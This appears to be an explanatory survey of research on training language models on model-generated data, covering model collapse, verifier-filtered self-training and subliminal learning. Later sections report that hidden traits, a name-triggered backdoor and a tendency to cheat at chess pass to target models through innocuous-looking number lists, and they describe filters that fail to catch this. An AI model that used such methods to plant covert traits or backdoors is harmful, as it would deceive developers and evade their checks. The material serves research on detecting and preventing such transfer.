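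In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) use this argument to show that a chain of models must eventually give only one answer if each trains only on a finite sample of the previous model's output. They distinguish early collapse, when rare content starts to disappear, from late collapse, when the output has little in common with the original data. They add that, besides sampling, errors can come from a model being unable to represent the data or from training not finding the best fit.

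They tested this on OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles lowered its perplexity on test articles from 115 to 34. The model then read each 64-token block of the training text and wrote the next 64 tokens, and the next generation trained on these continuations. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points over the generations. Given a passage about church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When each round's training data included a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly, although these models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five.

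The models generated text with beam search, which looks for a highly likely continuation instead of randomly sampling one. This made the text more predictable than ordinary samples, so the decoding method probably caused some of the damage.

### Keeping the original data

In the ten-response example, the rare answer could always return if the original responses stayed in the training set. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested this in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) by training a new language model from scratch in every round. The original data was TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by OpenAI models. In one condition, each model's stories replaced the previous training set, and in the other they were added to it.

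For a model with 9 million parameters, the loss on real test stories started at 1.82. By the fourth model, it had risen to 2.39 when newly generated stories replaced the earlier training data, and fallen to 1.74 when they were added to it. The accumulated set was four times as large by then, but replacement still gave a loss of 2.18 with a set of the same size. Sampling at temperature 0.3 instead of 1 raised the loss to 5.82 with replacement but hardly changed it with accumulation.

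A theorem about linear regression explains the difference. Suppose that each round adds $T$ data points with $d$ inputs and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. After $n$ rounds, the expected errors are

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n \qquad\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2}$$

If each round's data replaces the previous data, every round adds the same amount of squared error. If the data accumulates instead, the data from round $i$ makes up $1/i$ of the training set when it is added, so its noise contributes $1/i^2$ as much squared error as it would under replacement. The total over all rounds therefore stays below $\pi^2/6$ (about 1.64) times the error that one round adds under replacement. The table gives the error relative to that of a model fitted to the real data alone.

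| Rounds | Replace | Replace with a growing set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

Accumulation therefore limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites later work by Joshua Kazdan and colleagues in which a model trained on accumulated data ended up worse than one trained only on real data. The TinyStories models trained on accumulated data did improve, probably because each trained on more text than the last.

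Neither experiment closely resembles fine-tuning a finished model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained every model from scratch, so all of its knowledge came from the experiment's training text, whereas a finished model already has most of its knowledge in its weights. Shumailov and colleagues started from a pre-trained model, but they wanted it to reproduce the full variety of Wikipedia text. A developer who fine-tunes a model to solve problems wants to eliminate many of its rare responses, because they are mistakes. The prompts also usually come from outside the self-training loop and stay the same.

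### Repeated self-training in larger models

In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) came closer to current practice by continuing to train the open models OLMo 2 7B and 13B. In each of three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens of text and trained on them. Each sample began with 0, 3 or 64 tokens of real pre-training text. The table shows average scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading.

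| Model | Before training | Three rounds, 0 tokens | Three rounds, 3 tokens | Three rounds, 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.9 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 65.3 | 63.6 | 63.1 | 63.6 |

The models lost between 0.9 and 2.2 points. Nakamura and colleagues also call this collapse, although it is far milder than OPT-125m's decline. Selecting text by perplexity after the first round at best returned the 7B model to its starting score. Training on the same amount of real text raised the 7B model's score to 60.6 and left the 13B model's at 65.3, so the training settings alone do not explain the losses.

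Nakamura and colleagues argue that studies reach different conclusions because their experiments differ. Studies that report collapse mostly use small models and unfiltered text, and they measure perplexity. Studies that report improvement use stronger models with carefully chosen prompts or filters, and they measure task success. The researchers conclude that the improvement comes from information that people build into the procedure. Their experiment supports only part of this, since they tested only one kind of filter, which did not check answers.

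Self-training can also make a model overconfident with little change in its test scores. In the five-round experiment by Sumit and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions went from 57.3% to 56.7%, and its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before. But after the researchers adjusted the model's temperature so that its confidence matched its accuracy, five rounds of training left it overconfident by 4.9 percentage points. Accuracy on the 20% of questions where it was most confident fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

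Most of the overconfidence could be corrected by choosing a new temperature after each round so that the average entropy of the model's predictions matched that of the adjusted starting model. This requires no labels and worked almost as well as choosing the temperature with labels. Replacing half of the generated answers with reference answers, a standard defence against collapse, left the model underconfident by 19 points.

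These results suggest that a few rounds of self-training affect confidence more than knowledge, at least for one small model trained with LoRA, but they do not show that more rounds would be harmless. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) repeatedly trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on its own text. After two rounds, perplexity on real text had improved from 30.9 to 23.0, which would have looked like progress to a developer tracking only perplexity, but the entropy of the model's predictions had fallen from 3.48 to 2.64. Perplexity then rose to 208 by the tenth round, compared with 29.7 when each round included 10% real text.

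### Sample, check, keep, train, repeat

Filtered self-training adds a verifier to the loop:

1. The current model writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A verifier accepts or rejects each response.
3. The developer keeps the accepted responses, often with a limit per prompt so that easy problems do not dominate.
4. SFT on these responses produces a new model.
5. The new model writes the next set of responses.

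If the verifier accepts response $y$ with probability $a(y)$, the training responses follow the distribution

$$q(y) = \frac{a(y)\, p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} a(y')\, p_\theta(y' \mid x)}$$

The verifier can only reweight responses that the model already gives, so a problem contributes nothing until at least one sample passes.

Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced an early version, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), in 2022. The model wrote one solution per problem, choosing the most likely token at each step, and the developers kept solutions with the right final answer. When an attempt failed, they gave the model the correct answer and had it write reasoning that led to it. *Beyond Human Data* reports that in preliminary experiments, giving the model the answer produced many more solutions with the right answer but faulty reasoning.

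ReST-EM, the method in *Beyond Human Data*, leaves out the second step and samples more solutions. Google's PaLM 2 wrote 32 solutions per MATH problem, or 64 per programming problem, and the researchers kept at most ten correct ones for each. They started each round of training from the original base model, so damage to the weights could not build up directly. Restarting gave about the same results on the training task as continuing from the latest model, and better results on a separate programming test.

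On MATH, repeating self-training helped slightly more than adding data to a single round. The largest model reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, compared with 40.3% after one round with three times as many samples. On programming, most of the gain came in the first round, and a second round reduced test accuracy while training accuracy continued to rise. The researchers suspect overfitting, since the programming dataset had only 2,342 problems, about a third as many as MATH.

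### Correct solutions from the model or from a stronger one

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, compared training on self-generated solutions with training on solutions from stronger models. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B on new mathematics problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then had the fine-tuned model attempt each problem 100 times. They trained a fresh copy of the base model on up to four of the correct attempts per problem. This copy did about as well as a model trained on the stronger models' solutions to twice as many problems.

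Having several solutions per problem explains only part of the advantage. With one solution per problem from each source, the self-generated set was still better by more than 1%. The base model also assigned the self-generated solutions a higher probability, which fits the familiarity hypothesis. However, the model that generated them had already been trained on the stronger models' solutions, so the experiment does not show that those solutions were unnecessary for the 7B model.

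As Setlur and colleagues trained a model on more of its own solutions to the same problems, accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K it eventually fell. They blame the check, which compares only final answers and therefore accepts solutions with irrelevant or wrong steps. To test this, they inserted steps that usually led to failure into solutions that still reached the correct answer. A model trained on these altered solutions did worse than the model that had generated the originals. Bansal and colleagues saw no such harm from faulty reasoning, but they had not deliberately added bad steps.

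### The arithmetic of filter precision

The *precision* of a filter is the share of accepted responses that are right. If a share $p$ of the samples is right, and the filter accepts a share $t$ of the right ones and $f$ of the wrong ones, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose 30% of samples are correct, and the filter accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 samples, it keeps 270 correct and 140 wrong, so about 66% of the kept data is correct. The table compares this filter with some alternatives.

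| Right samples accepted | Wrong samples accepted | Kept of 1,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 30% |
| 90% | 20% | 410 | 66% |
| 100% | 20% | 440 | 68% |
| 90% | 10% | 340 | 79% |
| 45% | 2% | 149 | 91% |

Accepting every right sample barely improves precision, while halving the share of wrong samples accepted adds 13 points. The last filter discards more than half of the right samples but still has the highest precision. Precision is also lower on harder problems. If only 5% of samples are right, a filter that accepts 90% of right samples and 20% of wrong ones keeps data that is 19% right, so the data is worst for the problems where the model most needs help.

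In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much precision helps. They trained Qwen3-4B on 1,300 of its own programs for APPS, a set of programming problems, and varied the share that passed every test.

| Share of training programs that were correct | Gain on new problems |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 points |
| 87.5% | 6.3 points |
| 75% | 5.4 points |
| 50% | 3.6 points |
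| 25% | 1.9 points |

The gain was almost exactly proportional to precision. At that rate, data that is 66% right would give a gain of about 4.9 points.

Rejecting correct programs did much less harm than accepting wrong ones. In a separate comparison with a fixed number of training programs, hiding three quarters of the correct programs for each problem changed accuracy by only 0.03 points, while replacing a quarter of the training programs with wrong ones reduced it by 1.6 points. This holds only if enough correct programs remain, and it may not extend to reinforcement learning. With GRPO, the model learned to avoid correct programs that the verifier rejected, which hurt its performance during training more than accepting wrong programs did.

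### Gains that compounded

Zhou and colleagues also ran the full loop on a harder task, writing a complete video game for the Godot engine from a one-paragraph brief. Qwen3-14B first trained on 111 reference games. In each round it wrote eight games per training brief, and the researchers kept those that the engine could launch without errors. They added these to the reference games and retrained from the base model. The table shows results for 25 briefs from genres absent from training.

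| Training | Games that launched cleanly | Briefs with a clean launch in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Reference games only | 8.8% | 84% |
| One round | 13.6% | 88% |
| Two rounds | 30.9% | 100% |
| Three rounds | 42.2% | 100% |
| One round with a loose filter | 8.6% | 84% |

The loose filter only checked that the engine opened the project and closed again. It accepted 887 of 888 games, of which 73 launched cleanly. Training on the accepted games gave no improvement.

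The strict filter's gains did not come only from having more data each round. Training on the same number of games as in the first round, but taken from a later model, gave a launch rate of 22.4% instead of 13.6%. This does not necessarily contradict Strozzi's finding that self-training amplifies existing ability without compounding, because Strozzi tested whether the model could solve new problems given many attempts. Here, the untrained loop had already produced a working game for 84% of the briefs in 32 attempts. All 815 rejected games in the first training batch contained syntax errors, so the model may mostly have become more reliable at writing valid code.

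Drawing more samples did not make up for a loose filter. On APPS, with 900 training programs in each condition, a strict filter applied to 8 samples per problem beat a loose one applied to 32 by 1.8 points. Going from 8 to 32 samples added 1.6 points with the strict filter and no measurable gain with the loose one. The comparison is biased towards the strict filter, though, because the loose set contained only programs that passed at least half of the tests and failed at least one. In another experiment, the strict filter's lead shrank from 3.0 points to 1.0 when the loose filter could also accept fully correct programs.

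### Where a biased verifier leads

The result of many rounds depends on the verifier's precision in a single round and on whether it accepts wrong responses at random or always accepts the same mistakes. The filter that accepts 90% of right responses and 20% of wrong ones illustrates this, if we assume that each new model reproduces the kept data exactly.

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right responses and 20% of wrong ones. If its errors are random, each round multiplies the odds of a right response by $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$. But suppose instead that a fifth of the wrong responses contain a mistake the verifier always accepts, and it rejects all the others. After the first round, the only wrong responses left contain that mistake, and they pass more often than right responses do.

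| Round | Right, random errors | Right, one accepted mistake | Samples accepted, one accepted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% | 41% |
| 2 | 90% | 63% | 93% |
| 3 | 98% | 61% | 94% |

In the last two columns, the model becomes less accurate while the verifier accepts more of its responses, so a developer who tracked only the acceptance rate would not notice the decline.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove a related result for linear regression. Their verifier has its own estimate $\theta_c$ of the true parameters $\theta^*$, and it accepts a generated data point $(x, y)$ if

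$$|y - x^\top \theta_c| \leq r\,\lVert x \rVert + \sigma_c$$

where a smaller $r$ makes the verifier stricter and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. Filtering reduces random error in the model's estimate but pulls it towards $\theta_c$. Early rounds can therefore help a model that started with little data. Over many rounds, the model converges to $\theta_c$, and a stricter verifier only gets it there sooner. For example, if the true value is 10 and the verifier's estimate is 11, a model that starts at 14 improves, while one that starts at 10.2 gets worse.

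Yi and colleagues found early gains in practice with a small image model trained on 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of filtered self-training, its images looked comparable to those from a model trained on all 60,000 real digits. Without the filter, the model's images degraded badly.

In Zhou and colleagues' APPS experiments, the tests in the filter also defined success, so a stricter filter brought the training data closer to the goal. For games, passing the launch check was weaker evidence of success, because a game can launch cleanly and still fail to follow its brief. A judge model not used in training counted the games that both launched and followed the brief. These rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100 attempts over the three rounds, while clean launches rose from 8.8 to 42.2. The share of launching games that followed the brief therefore fell from more than half to about a third.

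## What else does a model inherit from the model that wrote its targets?

The filters in the previous section check what a response contains or does, such as whether a program runs. Responses can pass any such check and still change the target model in ways unrelated to their subject. In *subliminal learning*, the target model picks up a trait of the generator, such as a favourite animal, from data unrelated to that trait. A reader could see copied style in the text but would not notice these traits.

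### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025 and published their results in *Nature* in April 2026. Their basic experiment uses copies of a single model:

1. A system prompt, which is an instruction that comes before the conversation, tells the generator that it loves owls.
2. The generator continues thousands of short lists of random numbers.
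3. A filter removes every response that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. SFT trains a fresh copy of the model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the trained copy for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

As a control, another copy trains on lists that the model wrote without the system prompt. Any effect of training on numbers in general should appear in both copies.

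According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), models trained on number lists from GPT-4.1 named the generator's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control. Training on the generator's code also passed on its preferences. Number lists from a generator with harmful tendencies made the target model produce harmful responses, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

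The training signal is again the difference between the generator's distribution and the target model's. The system prompt acts as privileged context and changes which numbers the generator writes. The change is tiny in any one list, but it adds up over 10,000 lists. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) trained a simple classifier to tell lists written under such a prompt from control lists. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

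### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about models that share a starting point. Suppose that both models have parameters $\theta_0$, and that the generator's parameters then change by a small amount $\Delta$, which gives it the trait. If the target model takes one small training step $\delta$ towards the generator's outputs, then

$$\langle \Delta, \delta \rangle \geq 0$$

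so the step cannot point away from the generator, whatever the training inputs are. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the core of the argument. Let the matrix $J$ describe how each output on the training inputs responds to each parameter. The generator's outputs then differ from the target model's by about $J\Delta$. With a squared-error loss and learning rate $\eta$, the first step is

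$$\delta = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \langle \Delta, \delta \rangle = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The SFT loss gives the same sign on average. When $\Delta$ is small, $q(y) - p(y)$ is approximately $p(y)\,\langle \nabla_\theta \log p(y), \Delta\rangle$. Substituting this into the identity from the first section again gives a sum of squares.

A model with two weights shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the second weight sets the preference for owls and slightly affects a numerical output. The generator's second weight has risen by 1, and the target model takes one step with a learning rate of 1 to match the generator's numerical output.

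| Effect of second weight on generator's output | Effect on target model's output | Gap to close | Step on target's second weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.25 |

The step is the gap multiplied by the target model's own effect. In the first two rows, the models share a starting point, so the signs cancel and the preference for owls grows. In the third row, the same weight has a different effect in each model, so matching the numbers weakens the preference.

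The theorem is narrower than the experiments because it covers only a single training step and assumes that the generator's weights have changed, whereas a system prompt changes no weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a way to connect the theorem to the experiments that use a system prompt. In its account, the prompt is roughly equivalent to adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, and training on the lists reproduces that vector in the target model.

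*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests subliminal learning over many training steps. The experiment used a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs. One copy learned to recognise digits. A second copy, with the same starting weights, learned only to match the first copy's spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits, although it had never trained on one.

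On 78% of steps, the updates had a component in the direction that improves digit recognition, though it was very small, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When the researchers removed that component from each update, accuracy fell to chance (10%), but the network matched the spare outputs as well as before. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that a shared starting point was necessary in the same kind of network. Zhang and Chen found that transfer weakens once the generator has moved too far from that starting point.

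The requirement is less strict for language models. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model in the original work, but *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found weak transfer between different base models. Phantom transfer, a related effect in which the generator answers ordinary instructions, crosses between models more easily. People and judge models can often find faint traces of the preference in its training data, so ordinary learning from content may explain it.

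### How widely traits transfer

Van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the number experiment with three open models. The effect was strong in Qwen2.5 7B, smaller in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. For example, Qwen named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. Preferences for politicians generally transferred more strongly than preferences for animals, and a few animals became less popular after training on lists from a model that favored them. Lists of chess moves transferred preferences less well than lists of numbers. Single-digit numbers worked better than three-digit ones, although the researchers had expected a smaller set of possible numbers to carry less information.

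They trained every model with the same kind of LoRA adapter, and whether a trait transfers depends heavily on the training method. An adapter's *rank* limits how many independent directions each layer's weights can change in. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when training updated all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen model, trained under a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers under that prompt and in 1% under Qwen's default prompt. A developer who tests a model under only one prompt could therefore miss an inherited trait.

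Feng and colleagues showed that the effect also occurs without LoRA. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for all ranks, which was too low for the smallest adapters. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the smallest adapters transferred the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a generator with a preference for cats, a model with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned model did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. At the higher ranks, repeating 10,000 lists for 40 passes worked much less well than training on new lists. The training recipe or the amount of data may therefore explain the near-absence of an effect in Ministral as much as the model does.

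Many kinds of text can also carry a trait from one model to another. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) transmitted animal preferences to Qwen2.5 7B through eight tasks that nobody had used for this purpose, including lists of colours, names and minerals, common-sense reasoning and news summaries. Lists of names transmitted the preference for all nine animals tested. With summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, but one for giraffes did not transfer at all. The two reasoning tasks showed a clear effect only when the test questions also asked for written reasoning.

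A target model may end up with a related trait instead of the generator's own. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much training raised the probability of each of 30 colours, animals or cities. Training on responses from a generator prompted to prefer emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". The generator's own trait gained the most in 222 of 900 cases (25%), compared with the 3% expected by chance, but another trait gained more in the rest. A test for one exact trait can therefore underestimate the transfer.

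Most of this evidence concerns simple preferences. Dubiński and colleagues tested more complex traits, including the ability to count letters. They trained a copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on counting, had it answer 11,000 general instructions, removed anything about letters or spelling, and trained the original model on the rest. The original model's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. In a control run, they trained it on its own answers to the same instructions, and its accuracy was 26.6%.

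Number lists also transferred a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The generator replied in French to prompts with a female name. After training on its number lists, the target model did so for 23.5% of such prompts and for none with male names. In another experiment, training on number lists from a generator steered to cheat at chess raised the share of games in which the target model tried to cheat from 10.9% to 58.3%. Both experiments trained the target model on the generator's token probabilities, which carry more information than its words alone.

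The counting result suggests another possible explanation for some of the earlier differences between generators. Gemma 2 2B learned more from its own instruction-tuned version than from any other generator, which Xu and colleagues attributed to compatibility. The two models share a starting point, so Gemma 2 2B may also have gained some ability from responses that did not demonstrate it.

### What filters can and cannot remove

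These results mean that removing every mention of a trait does not reliably stop its transfer. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested this with paraphrases. The researchers prompted GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had it paraphrase ordinary sentences they supplied. A judge model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. The researchers then trained one copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the remaining paraphrases and another on paraphrases written without the prompt. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between how often the two copies named the animal.

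| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences criticising the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 | – |
| Elephant | +2.6 | – |
| Wolf | +2.1 | – |

The result for owls was not statistically significant. For dolphins and eagles, the preference grew about as much when the training text insulted the animal. A second judge found that fewer than 0.5% of those paraphrases had softened the criticism, so a change of meaning is unlikely to explain the effect.

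An alternative is to filter by influence, using gradients to estimate how much each token pushes the model towards the trait. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on three models. The best one worked well for a preference for dogs in Qwen2.5 3B, where the 10% of tokens ranked most influential produced the whole effect, but much less well for a preference for elephants in the same model. Removing whole lists was less reliable than removing individual tokens.

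Removing *divergence tokens* usually worked better. These are the tokens where generators with different traits would have written different numbers. But finding them requires copies of the generator with other traits, and all of these methods require the developer to know which trait to look for.

Egan and colleagues avoid the second requirement by looking at weights instead of text. They train the same base model separately on several datasets from one generator. The trait should change the weights by about the same amount each time, while the abilities that the tasks teach should vary. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average weight change and $S$ measures how the changes vary between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

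$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1} \bar\Delta$$

Suppose three datasets move the model by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 along the trait direction and by 6, 1.5 and 1.5 along a direction for mathematical ability. The average is larger for mathematics (3 against 1), but so is the variance (4.5 against about 0.0067). Dividing each average by its variance gives about 0.67 for mathematics and 150 for the trait, so the trait dominates the estimate.

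Removing this direction from the weight changes suppressed the animal preferences with little loss in task performance. Amplifying it made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which would alert a developer to a trait they didn't know about. The experiments used only one model, and the generator had the same system prompt for every task, which favours a method that relies on consistency.

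Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, also read traits from weights. Their method needs only one trained model and identified the trait in nearly every case. They also found that a preference learned from number lists can affect pictures. When an image generator used the trained model to interpret prompts, the generator drew the preferred animal more often.

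### When a model trains on its own responses

A model's own responses are the closest possible match to its wording, which helps it learn and preserve its abilities, as described in earlier sections. When a model is trained on its own responses, the generator and the trained model also share a starting point, and hidden traits transfer best under that condition. Selecting responses by likelihood may have a similar effect, because it tends to favour generators related to the target model.

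Training on its own text does not always strengthen a model's quirks. Unaltered samples still provide no signal on average, and Dubiński and colleagues' control run changed counting accuracy by less than a point. Training can pass on or amplify a trait only if the generator differs from the target model. The difference may come from a system prompt that the developer removes before training, as in the experiments above, or from further training. For example, when Microsoft AI trained an earlier checkpoint on a later one's responses, the earlier checkpoint could have picked up the later one's bad habits along with its reasoning, even if the final answers had been checked.

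Sampling at a low temperature can also reinforce a visible trait, such as a habit of naming owls, if the model's most likely response already shows it.

Some methods of limiting forgetting may make hidden transfer worse. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, preferences transferred more strongly when penalties kept the adapter's weights small, and also when the adapter was low-rank. Feng and colleagues suggest that a preference is a simple change to the model, and that constrained training favours simple changes. They leave open whether the same holds for on-policy self-distillation. Gisler and colleagues recommend testing the generator itself for unwanted traits, since its outputs may not show them.

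### Responses from an older model

Stored responses can also pass on behaviour that was acceptable when the generator wrote them. An older model may refuse requests that its developer now allows, or make mistakes that the current model would avoid. SFT on its responses teaches the current model to do the same. This behaviour is visible in the text, unlike a hidden preference, but a developer has to reread the dataset to find it whenever the rules change.

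Google DeepMind's *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) presents fresh responses from the model itself as a way around stale data. Consistency training teaches a model to respond in the same way to prompts that differ only in an irrelevant cue, such as the user's own opinion. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives the loss for the version that trains on text. The starting model answers a clean prompt $x_0$, and the target model learns to give that answer $y$ to the other prompts in the set $\mathcal{X}$:

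$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X} \setminus \{x_0\}} \log p_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_0)$$

For example, the clean prompt might ask whether a proof is correct, and a second version might add that the user is sure it is. The model trains on the second prompt paired with its own answer to the first. This is a form of self-distillation in which the generator's prompt leaves out a misleading cue, rather than adding a helpful one as usual.

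Training on text protected models against jailbreaks better than training to match internal activations, but the activation method had almost no effect on how often models refused harmless requests. Neither method removes faults that the model already shows on clean prompts, and the 2026 paper cites a finding by Africa and Mani that consistency training can worsen existing misalignment. Fresh responses therefore keep a model from inheriting an older model's behavior, but they still reproduce the current model's behavior, including its faults.

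### Recording which model wrote the data

A developer can assess any of these risks only if they know which model wrote the responses. Some developers publish this, as in the reports on K2-Horizon and Nemotron 3 Ultra, but these examples do not show how often public datasets include this information.

A record of how a dataset was generated also needs more than the model's name. In Gisler and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 nano wrote both the paraphrases that carried a preference and the control paraphrases, and only the system prompt differed. A record would have to include that prompt to distinguish the two datasets. In other cases, it would have to include the exact checkpoint, the sampling settings and any model that rewrote the responses afterwards.
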